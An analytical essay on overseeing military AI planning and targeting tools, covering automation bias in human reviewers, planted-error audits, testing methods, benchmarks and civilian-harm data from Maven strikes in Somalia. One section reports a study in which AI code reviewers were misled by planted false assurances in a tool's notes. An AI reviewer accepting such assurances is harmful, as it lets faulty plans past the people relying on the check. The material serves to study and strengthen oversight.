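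The AI reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right side after seeing a correct one. The 7% rate was the same with and without the countdown, but the average error in those 38 cases was higher under time pressure, at 28 percentage points compared with 19.

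Each condition had only 19 cases. No comparison group repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency between two sessions. Still, the result suggests that hurried experts may be no more likely to accept a wrong answer, but the wrong answers they accept may be further from the truth. Experts with more experience relied less on the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. The effect may depend on which step is rushed. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes a study in which people had less time either to look at the case or to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer. Less time to look had no consistent effect, while less time to reconsider usually made people rely on the AI less. This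 makes sense because people with no time to reconsider tend to keep their own first answer, whether it is right or wrong.

A tool's reliability also affects how closely people check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so 4% of cases end in an error. A better tool is wrong in only 2% of cases, but its reviewer has grown used to good answers and catches only 20% of the errors. The better tool is still safer overall, because only 1.6% of cases end in an error.

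If fog, new equipment or a damaged sensor raises the better tool's error rate to 30%, a reviewer who still catches only 20% of errors lets them through in 24% of cases. The more vigilant reviewer would let them through in 12%. It is reasonable for a reviewer to check less when the tool is usually right, but that habit leaves the headquarters exposed when conditions change and it most needs the review.

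Much of the research may overstate automation bias in trained crews. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. An officer who will have to answer for a decision has more reason to check than they did. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Similar studies that did find the bias had much weaker evidence for it.

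### Freedom to refuse

Doctrine gives commanders the authority to reject a plan, but the officers who prepare the decision may have less freedom in practice. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The organisation would be at fault for the resulting errors, and training individual reviewers to be more critical wouldn't correct them. In the Gettysburg case, the Navy listed a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes, even though speaking up was part of everyone's job.

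*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If approving a plan takes one click but refusing it requires a written justification and an awkward call to the commander, some reviewers will approve plans they doubt.

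The system's default when nobody responds also affects the reviewer's freedom. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people consider harmful inaction less blameworthy than equally harmful action. If a plan goes ahead unless someone stops it, a doubtful reviewer can let it pass by doing nothing. Treating silence as refusal is generally safer, because approval then takes a deliberate act. But that default could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, because refusing to fire may let the missile through.

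### What review is worth

Imperfect review can still be worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. The table shows the results per 1,000 plans for two tools. One tool's plans are valid 70% of the time, like one vendor's in DASH-2, and the other's are valid 97% of the time, like those of the best tool in DASH-3.

| Valid plans from the tool | Bad plans stopped | Bad plans approved | Good plans refused |
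|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 240 | 60 | 70 |
| 97% | 24 | 6 | 97 |

With the first tool, the reviewer is clearly useful. With the second, four out of five refusals are mistakes, so review is worthwhile only if approving a bad plan is at least four times as harmful as refusing a good one. That is easily true when a refusal causes a ten-minute delay and a bad plan could destroy a school, but it may not be when a refusal means using a slower or worse plan by a tired officer.

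Algorithm aversion, or distrust of a system's output, can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct data from their own system. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would make this kind of mistake more likely. They need to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, which requires outside evidence, relevant training or both.

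The experiments give some reason for optimism about trained people. The cadets resisted most wrong advice that they could check, and the pathologists were more accurate with AI than without it. But a commander can't accept a tool's errors merely because someone reviews its output. The commander would need an estimate of how many errors the reviewers stop under working conditions, and the published results of the DASH trials don't include one.

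### Better ways to review

A simple change is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the tool's answer. According to research that Liu and Gao summarise, this reduces over-reliance. The West Point experiment used the same order, so its participants may have done better than officers who see the recommendation first.

Reviewers take longer when they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. In the experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs*, showing the AI's answer at the start was faster and, in many settings, equally accurate. Time pressure widened this difference in speed and slightly increased over-reliance among people who saw the advice after giving their own first answer. So judging first doesn't solve the problem of rushed reviews. It suits single questions, such as whether an aircraft is hostile, but reviewers can't write an entire course of action just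 to check one. For plans, an officer could instead list beforehand the conditions that any good answer must meet, such as using only open airfields, and then compare the plan with the list.

**Showing the source and age of data** next to each fact addresses the lack of independent evidence. A label such as "Open, status report of 0010, not checked since" gives a reviewer a reason to call the airfield, and two reports labeled with the same origin reveal double counting. Reading the labels takes only a few seconds, but someone still has to look for the missing fact. Commanders reportedly bypassed such age warnings before the Minab strike, so labels need a rule about what happens when a fact is too old.

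Sending doubtful cases to experts saves the most time. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plans are wrong, and that experts can review 100 plans and catch 80% of the errors in them. If they choose plans at random, they will review about five wrong plans and catch four. If they review the 100 plans in which the software has the least confidence, and 30 of those are wrong, they will catch 24. But if the software's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, as it was for several language models in one test, they will again catch about four. Experts can also use signs of doubt that don't depend on the software's confidence, such as the age of a record, disagreement between sensors or a nearby school. They should also review some plans at random to learn how often the software is wrong when its confidence is high.

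**Planting known errors** measures how vigilant the reviewers are. Airport security systems do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors they missed. If they found 24 real errors in the same period, there were probably about $24/0.8 = 30$, so they missed about six.

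That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Reviewers would look much better if the planted error were a fighter reported in two places at once than if it were a wrong date in a database. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and nobody must ever act on one, so they are safest in exercises and copies of old cases. If people check reliable tools less because they rarely see a mistake, regular planted errors may also keep them alert.

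These methods work best together. Source labels help reviewers find errors, routing determines where they spend their time, and planted errors show whether the arrangement works. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors in the morning but 40% after ten hours on shift, a commander knows to shorten the shifts.

### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer could read 6,000 plans an hour, so review time would no longer be short. But it might share the first tool's data and blind spots, and it can be too deferential.

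Liu and Gao tested this with language models that looked for security flaws in computer code. They gave each model a function, which is a short piece of a program, along with notes from an automated analysis tool. In some notes, they planted either a false assurance that the code contained a necessary safety check or a false alarm that one was missing. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

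True notes barely improved accuracy. False assurances lowered the share of real flaws found by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models were thus much more likely to verify warnings than assurances.

In a headquarters, "the airfield is open" is an assurance of this kind. An AI reviewer that accepts it will approve the same faulty plan that a hurried officer would. These models were reviewing code and could see all the code they needed. That is easier than judging a plan with missing facts, so a military reviewer might do worse.

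Instructions to treat the notes critically didn't reliably help. The best of them worked in the first set of tests but failed on new data. Even a checklist can make judgments worse. In a preliminary test, one model judged ten of 30 pairs correctly without the tool's notes but only five or six when it had to work through them as a checklist, because it declared more functions safe after finishing the list.

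A verification step worked better. The model first checked each of the tool's claims against the code in a separate request, then judged the function with the refuted claims in view. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs when the tool's notes gave false assurances, and did no harm when the notes were true. A second model's gain was about half as large and wasn't statistically significant.

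For planning, the equivalent would be a program that extracts every factual claim from a plan, compares each with a current source and shows a person the conflicts. The choice of source matters more than the choice of model, because a program that checks "airfield open" against the same database the planning tool used will confirm the error. A human reviewer may also accept a report of "no conflicts found" too readily. Planting errors in plans would show how often the program and the human reviewer miss the same mistake.

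### What Congress heard

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the armed forces or a company that builds the tools, so the panel wasn't a cross-section of opinion. The panel's warning still fits the evidence about time and independent sources, but the evidence that trained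 reviewers defer too much is weaker.

Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House on July 17. The bill would have the Pentagon identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems. For intentionally lethal uses, it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop".

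Naming a responsible person should encourage careful checking and make it easier for that person to refuse a plan. But an officer who approves a plan after two seconds, using the same stale record as the software, still counts as a human in the loop. Small Wars Journal argues that the answer can't be reduced to "who clicks last". Lawmakers could ask for evidence that the review works, for instance by requiring commands to report what share of planted errors their reviewers catch and how long each decision takes.

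## What testing can find before use

Reviewers check one plan at a time, often in a hurry and without knowing the right answer. Testers can build cases in advance, so they know which airfield is closed and which record is false, and they can repeat each case as often as they like. But they have to guess which cases will matter, and they can test only a limited number of them.

### What a clean result means

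Suppose a tool handles 300 test cases without a failure. A tool that fails in a share $p$ of cases passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With 300 tests, the probability of seeing no failures drops below 5% once the failure rate $p$ exceeds about 1%. A clean result therefore puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ clean tests, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$, which is about 10% for 30 tests and 0.1% for 3,000.

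The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble those the tool will meet in use. If all 300 had clear skies, the result doesn't show how the tool performs under cloud. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. In DASH-2, for example, thousands of solutions answered only about 20 problems. If a tool tends to get a whole problem right or wrong, it could score perfectly on 20 problems and still mishandle up to 14% of situations.

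Small samples also make high scores uncertain. If the 97% in DASH-3 came from 30 plans, 29 of which passed, the true rate could be near 83%. If it came from 300 plans, the true rate would probably be at least 94%.

Random testing is poor at finding rare dangers. If a dangerous condition arises in 1 case in 200, a random set of 100 tests has a 61% chance of missing it. It takes about 600 tests to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Even then, a tool that fails only sometimes in that condition may pass the one test that includes it by luck.

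Testers need fewer cases to find failures under a rare, dangerous condition if they include that condition on purpose. Suppose a tool fails in none of 300 ordinary cases and in 20 of 50 cases with the dangerous condition. If the condition arises in about 0.5% of real cases, the overall failure rate is only about 0.2%. A reader given only the overall rate would miss that the tool fails 40% of the time when the danger is present, so testers should report results for each condition separately.

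### Eight ways to test

No single method finds every kind of error.

| Method | Errors it is good at finding | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Failures under combinations of known conditions | Failures under conditions nobody listed |
| Changing one fact | Omitted conditions | False facts that the tool uses correctly |
| Planted bad records | Stale facts, double counting, wrong association | Bad records of a kind nobody planted |
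| Rule-checkers | Impossible plans | Workable-looking plans that rest on a false fact |
| Simulation | Errors that build up over many steps | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Field trials with crews | Undue deference, overload, misread displays | Rare failures |
| Silent running | Unwarranted confidence, errors on real and messy data | Errors that the staff make too |
| Monitoring and retesting | New errors after an update or a change in conditions | The first harmful error of each kind |

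**Scenario coverage** starts with a list of conditions that could matter. Five conditions with two values each make 32 combinations, but most pairs of conditions can share a test. These six tests include every combination of any two conditions:

| Test | Sky | Airfield | IFF | Building record | Data link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Open | Working | New | Up |
| 2 | Cloudy | Closed | Working | Old | Up |
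| 3 | Cloudy | Open | Faulty | Old | Up |
| 4 | Cloudy | Open | Faulty | New | Down |
| 5 | Clear | Closed | Faulty | New | Down |
| 6 | Clear | Closed | Working | Old | Down |

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten such conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of conditions. Some failures need three conditions at once, though, and none of the six tests combines cloud, a closed airfield and faulty IFF. On the evening of the Gettysburg shootdown, the cruiser had IFF faults, an interrupted data link and reduced radar coverage. Testers also choose these cases instead of sampling them, so the share of tests passed doesn't estimate how often the tool will fail in use.

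The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), its main rulebook for operational tests of AI, lists this approach (combinatorial testing) and two others. In differential testing, testers give the same cases to two tools and examine where the results disagree. This takes few resources but misses errors that both tools share. In fuzz testing, they give a tool malformed input, such as a message with no time stamp, which it should reject or query. Some tools in DASH-2 failed to recognise particular messages, and fuzz testing could find this fault before an exercise.

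**Changing one fact** shows whether a tool uses that fact. In the search for the boat in the bay, the camera is the better choice until the chance of cloud exceeds 25%. Testers can run the tool with a 10% chance of cloud, change only that number to 60%, and run it again. The tool's choice should switch from the camera to the radar.

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so one pair of runs proves little. If the tool picks the camera in 18 of 20 runs under clear skies and 17 of 20 under cloud, it is probably ignoring the cloud. Testers should also change something irrelevant, such as the boat's name, and check that the plan stays the same. They should phrase the weather in several ways, because a model may react to "cloudy" but miss "overcast at 300 metres". The method suits planning because testers don't need to know the best plan, only how the answer should change.

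Testers can use **planted bad records** to check how the software handles faulty data. To test for double counting, they can send the coastal radar's report again under the ship's name. The fused track's stated error should stay at 10 metres, and a drop to 7.1 shows that the software counted the report twice. To test for stale facts, they can mark 40 current schools as military buildings in a copy of a target database and supply recent images that show the schools. If the tool flags 30 of them, its estimated catch rate is 75%, give or take 13 percentage points. Testers must also count how many correct records it flags, since a tool that flagged everything would catch all 40. No tool can catch a stale record if nothing in its input contradicts that record.

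**A rule-checker** is a separate program that tests each plan against fixed rules and rejects any plan that breaks one. If an aircraft can fly 1,200 kilometres and a plan sends it 700 kilometres out and 700 back without refuelling, the checker calculates a total of 1,400 and rejects the plan. Unlike the other methods, it can check every plan during actual use as well as in tests.

A rule that catches one common fault can remove many errors. In DASH-2, 30% of one vendor's recommendations were invalid, and a single fault probably caused at least two-thirds of those. If it caused exactly two-thirds, a rule that caught it would remove 200 of the 300 invalid recommendations in every 1,000. Of the 800 left, 100 would be invalid, or 12.5%.

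The checker, like a human reviewer, needs a source for airfield status and weather that the planning tool doesn't use. Legal rules are harder to encode than fuel limits because they require judgement. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests training small models to check plans against military rules and refer doubtful plans to a person. These models would also make errors and need their own tests.

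**Simulation** lets testers run situations too rare or dangerous to stage. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), three language models played nations in 90 simulated multi-turn crises. All three models chose civilian objects as targets in some runs, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The average civilian harm score of their choices rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an increase that single-question tests would have missed.

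The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old, and they acted with no officer approving their choices. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. A simulator also can't expose errors involving anything it leaves out, as the DASH trials showed with weather. Testers can look for such gaps by replaying recorded exercises in the simulator and comparing the results.

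Field trials test the crew and the tool together. Each crew should work both with and without the tool, and half should start with it so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Each crew should also face both a quiet hour and a very busy one, because a display that works for 10 cases an hour may fail at 40.

Trials are expensive, and their samples are smaller than they look. If 12 crews each make 25 decisions, the total is 300, but one crew's decisions tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same crew, the 300 carry about as much information as

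$$\frac{300}{1+24\times 0.1} \approx 88$$

independent ones. A trial without failures would then put the failure rate below about 3%, instead of 1%.

**Silent running** means that the tool processes live data while the staff work without seeing its output. Suppose that over a month the tool and the staff disagree on 60 of 2,000 cases. Investigators can examine all 60, but they should also check some of the 1,940 agreements, because the same stale record can mislead both the tool and the staff. If 1% of the agreements are wrong, a random sample of 100 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. The comparison also provides records for testing the tool's stated confidence, at least in cases where someone later learns the truth. It can't show how the staff would react to the tool's advice, and results from a quiet month are weak evidence of how the tool would perform in war.

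Monitoring and retesting continue after release. If the old and new versions of a model both pass 291 of 300 saved cases, the new version may still have corrected nine old failures and introduced nine new ones, so testers have to compare results case by case. Small changes in the overall error rate are hard to detect. If an update doubles the rate from 2% to 4%, testers need about 1,100 fresh cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

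### Benchmarks for military language models

Researchers have begun to publish tests of language models on military tasks, and the results depend heavily on the task. ARMOR 2025 uses 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models drafted the questions from official texts, and people checked them. The scores Johns and colleagues published range from 81% to 95%, with Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scoring highest. The models did less well on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions.

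The benchmark's questions supply facts that an officer would have to establish. One states that an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and that its military advantage is significant, then asks which legal limit applies. A model that answers correctly can still approve an attack on a school when it is in use, if the database lists the school as a barracks. Johns and colleagues themselves warn that the benchmark doesn't measure long-range planning or sensor uncertainty, and that high scores don't show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

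*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to staff work. It tests mission analysis, the first step of planning, in which the staff read everything available and set out the tasks, the limits, the risks and what the commander still needs to know. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items covering the points a good brief should make and the mistakes it should avoid. Twenty models then wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words.

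The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Models did worst on points that no document stated:

| Where the required point comes from | Share of such points that the briefs made |
|---|---|
| One document states it | 58% |
| It takes facts from several documents | 49% |
| The planner must infer it | 33% |

About 60% of the missed points were plain omissions, and fewer than 2% involved wrong or unsupported content, though 28% were left unclassified. One brief by Claude Opus 5 referred to "willing regional partners" where the documents named seven governments. The phrase is not false, but a planner would need the names. General Claude gives a similar example of a plan that left out cloud. These findings suggest that reviewers who look only for wrong statements will miss most of the problems.

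The briefs also contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed the scores of the five models tested by at most 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and did not always raise them. The word limit caused some omissions, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 without it.

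A safety filter can cause a different failure by cutting off a model's output. Claude Fable 5.1's filter stopped nine briefs mid-sentence, including every one the model wrote for one of the crises. A headquarters would want to know this before relying on the model.

Nobody knows whether a human staff would score above or below 62%, because the study includes no briefs written by people. With only ten crises, each model's score is uncertain by about 0.08. A language model graded the briefs. On items where a majority of four trained planners agreed, it matched their view 78% of the time, but the planners agreed only moderately with one another. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which builds planning software for the Pentagon, according to Drinkall. But they published the documents, briefs and grades, so others can check the results.

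*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on military decisions. Open-source models performed much worse when the terrain was complex or one side was far stronger, and realistic limits on deployment also harmed performance. A version that fits on a ship's hardware may be weaker than the one in a data centre, which is a reason to test a model on the computers that will run it in the field.

### Who must test

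The US Defense Department tests systems in two broad stages. Developmental testing checks a system while engineers are building it, and operational testing checks whether it works for ordinary users in realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the first stage. The office responsible for it acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult and that the methods are still emerging.

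For operational testing, the 2024 manual requires each armed service's test agency to evaluate the AI together with the rest of the system and its human users. Testers need an independent set of cases that the developers never see. These cases must cover unfamiliar conditions and allow for erroneous inputs. Testing must continue after the system enters service.

But the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models. The Department of Defense said it would update the manual when test procedures for such systems mature. General test policy may still apply, but the most detailed rules cover Maven's image-recognition models and not its language models.

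The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads the office that independently oversees these tests. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in use. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the deployment of good systems, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that his memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

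Accounts differ on how large the office was before the cuts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives figures by department that add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO for a starting figure of 126. On either count, the office has recovered only part of what it lost.

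The number of programmes on the oversight list of the Pentagon's operational test office fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were assigned more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. An interrupted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. However, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

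This oversight may not cover most new software. The letter cites GAO's finding that by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, a faster path for prototypes and rapid fielding. Staff worried that the armed services could use that route to avoid some tests. These figures show how much capacity the office has lost, but they aren't specific to AI, so they don't show how many AI tools went untested.

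The public can also see less of the office's work. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, and the letter's writers demanded to know why (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

The Responsible AI Division in the Pentagon's AI office had the task of building trust through testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by then, according to GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*.

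GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after release, and three didn't know. Four had not identified the operational risks (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and the answers date from the summer of 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to address the division's staffing and define the role of its Responsible AI council.

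### Fielding fast

In a January 2026 memorandum, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026), wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and that it wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" should be eliminated, and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. The board could presumably waive parts of the test manual, since the manual is department policy. Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks" (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

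A serious argument for fielding updates quickly is that delay also does harm if the new tool is better than the old one. Suppose that a headquarters handles 100 cases a day, and that the old model errs in 4% of them and the new one in 2%. A 90-day wait then causes 180 extra errors. Use also reveals faults that testers don't think of. Field use revealed the Patriot's clock problem, and a faster update would have given the battery at Dhahran a working system.

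However, the calculation depends on knowing that the new model makes fewer errors, which requires testing. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) accept that many barriers needed removing and that generative models change too often for a single pre-release test to be enough. They argue that limiting evaluation to 30 days is self-defeating, because operators will learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and will work around it. They also note that a presidential memorandum from June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it and directed no funding to it.

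Correcting errors during use works best when someone notices them quickly and can reverse the harm. If a model sends spare parts to the wrong base, staff will probably hear about it within days and can send another shipment. If it helps put a school on a target list, even a fast correction comes after the children are dead. In war, it may also take weeks to learn what a missile hit.

A delay in finding a fault does more harm when a model is used at large scale, because every headquarters with the same model has the same fault. At 340 targets a day, the average pace of the war with Iran, a fault that made 0.5% of target selections wrong would produce 17 wrong targets if it took ten days to discover.

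The amount of testing should therefore depend on whether people can undo the model's errors. A new model could start drafting supply schedules after a day of automated tests, while it also ran on targeting data without anyone acting on its output. Thirty days is enough time to rerun thousands of saved cases and planted records, if testers built them beforehand and kept them from the developers. It is probably too short for new trials with crews, which may have to wait until after the model enters service for less dangerous work. Even if the model then handled 300 representative targeting cases without an error, its failure rate could still be close to 1%. At the pace of the war with Iran, that would be three wrong targets a day, so someone would still have to check each target against a source that the model hadn't used.

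## Whether AI lowers the number of wrong decisions

A more accurate tool can leave an armed force making more wrong decisions in total, if the force uses it to make many more decisions. The total harm from errors is the product of three quantities that people often confuse:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{number of decisions} \times \text{errors per decision} \times \text{harm per error}.$$

Suppose a headquarters makes 100 decisions a day and gets 4% of them wrong, which is four errors. A new tool halves the error rate to 2%, and the headquarters uses it to make 1,000 decisions a day. It now makes 20 errors a day, five times as many as before. To keep the number at four, the tool would have to cut the error rate to 0.4%.

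A tenfold rise in the number of targets struck is realistic. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed.

Working faster doesn't always mean making more decisions. If a force works through a fixed list of 1,000 targets in one day instead of ten, halving the error rate still halves the errors. Similarly, a ship under missile attack can't choose how many contacts it must judge. The number of decisions matters most when a force sets its own pace and its target list grows with its capacity.

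The added cases may also be harder. Suppose the headquarters' original 100 cases are the best documented, and the tool cuts the error rate on them from 4% to 1%. The added 900 rest on thinner evidence, and the tool gets 5% of them wrong. The headquarters then makes 46 errors in 1,000 decisions, so its overall error rate rises from 4% to 4.6% even though the tool removed three-quarters of the errors on the original cases.

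Some errors can do far more harm than others. In a report made public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Whether or not AI played a part in those strikes, a tool that prevented ten mistaken strikes on empty warehouses but caused one with a similar death toll would reduce errors but increase deaths.

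### The case for fewer errors

Supporters of these tools point out that people make mistakes when they are busy or tired. Col. Ohlund said that in DASH-3 people often forgot the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how an Army corps developed Maven, describes the older targeting process as manual and full of opportunities for error.

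Much of that manual work was collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If those rough figures are right, an analyst with an hour for a case spent less than two minutes analysing it. Software that cut the gathering to six minutes would leave 54 minutes for analysis. The analyst could instead handle nearly eight cases in that hour, still with less than two minutes of analysis for each. Spending the saved time on analysis should lower the error rate, while spending it on more cases mostly raises the number of decisions.

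Machines can also detect things that people miss. A review in Lawfare of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* describes a live US raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

CNA, a US research organisation, makes the broadest argument. It analysed more than 2,000 instances of civilian harm, identified 12 pathways to that harm, and concluded that AI could help reduce the harm from each. This is good evidence that there are many errors for AI to prevent, but a force would still have to build tools for that purpose and use them. CSIS goes further and concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour because people validate the AI's labels, which assumes that the validation works.

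### What the Maven comparison measured

To show Maven's productivity, CSIS cites exercises in which an Army corps used a team of about 20 to match an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. The comparison comes from Probasco, who gives no error rate for either cell. The Iraq cell was the benchmark because it was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history, and the general who championed the project judged its progress by "the efficiency of targeting". The comparison therefore covers staffing and some measure of output, probably speed, but doesn't establish that the smaller team was as accurate.

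The two cells also worked under different conditions. One fought a war, while the other took part in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, where a mistake about a building's use would kill nobody. The head counts may not be comparable either. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, but at least 21 software companies contributed to the Maven project, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers.

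Later accounts go beyond what Probasco's study reported. Kahn and colleagues cite it for a hundredfold cut in the time needed "to accurately target", but the study's hundredfold difference was in staff. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Adm. Whitworth, then head of the agency that produced Maven's image-recognition models, said the small team had exceeded the Iraq cell's performance. He also described 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as an existing capability of Maven, whereas Probasco had called it a goal. If twenty people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

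The available evidence on accuracy is less favorable. In tests involving the same corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures compare people with the software alone, so a team using both might do better than either. Newer models may well do better too. Probasco also found that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and that operators sometimes switched algorithms off as a result.

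### US strikes in Somalia

The case against AI has more data about real strikes. Shabibi (2026) looked at Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition models arrived in December 2017, in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars. The Intercept published the analysis the same day, November 18, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years before and after Maven's arrival. The table's third row and the changes are calculated from these figures.

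| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | × 1.4 or more |
| Civilians killed per strike that harmed civilians | About 2.7 | About 2.5 | Little change |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |

Most of the increase came from the higher number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

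The rise in the share of harmful strikes may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in four. Civilian harm is also an imperfect measure of error, because commanders sometimes expect civilian deaths and approve a strike anyway, and a mistaken strike on an empty building doesn't appear in a casualty count.

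Several other changes could explain the increase. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required US forces to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules would probably raise both the number of strikes and the share that harm civilians, with or without AI. About nine months of the "before" period also fell under the new rules, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones.

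The number of strikes is harder to classify. If the new rules caused the increase, an analyst should adjust for it before judging Maven. But one of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster, so Maven may have caused some of the extra strikes. If it did, adjusting for them would hide part of the harm it caused.

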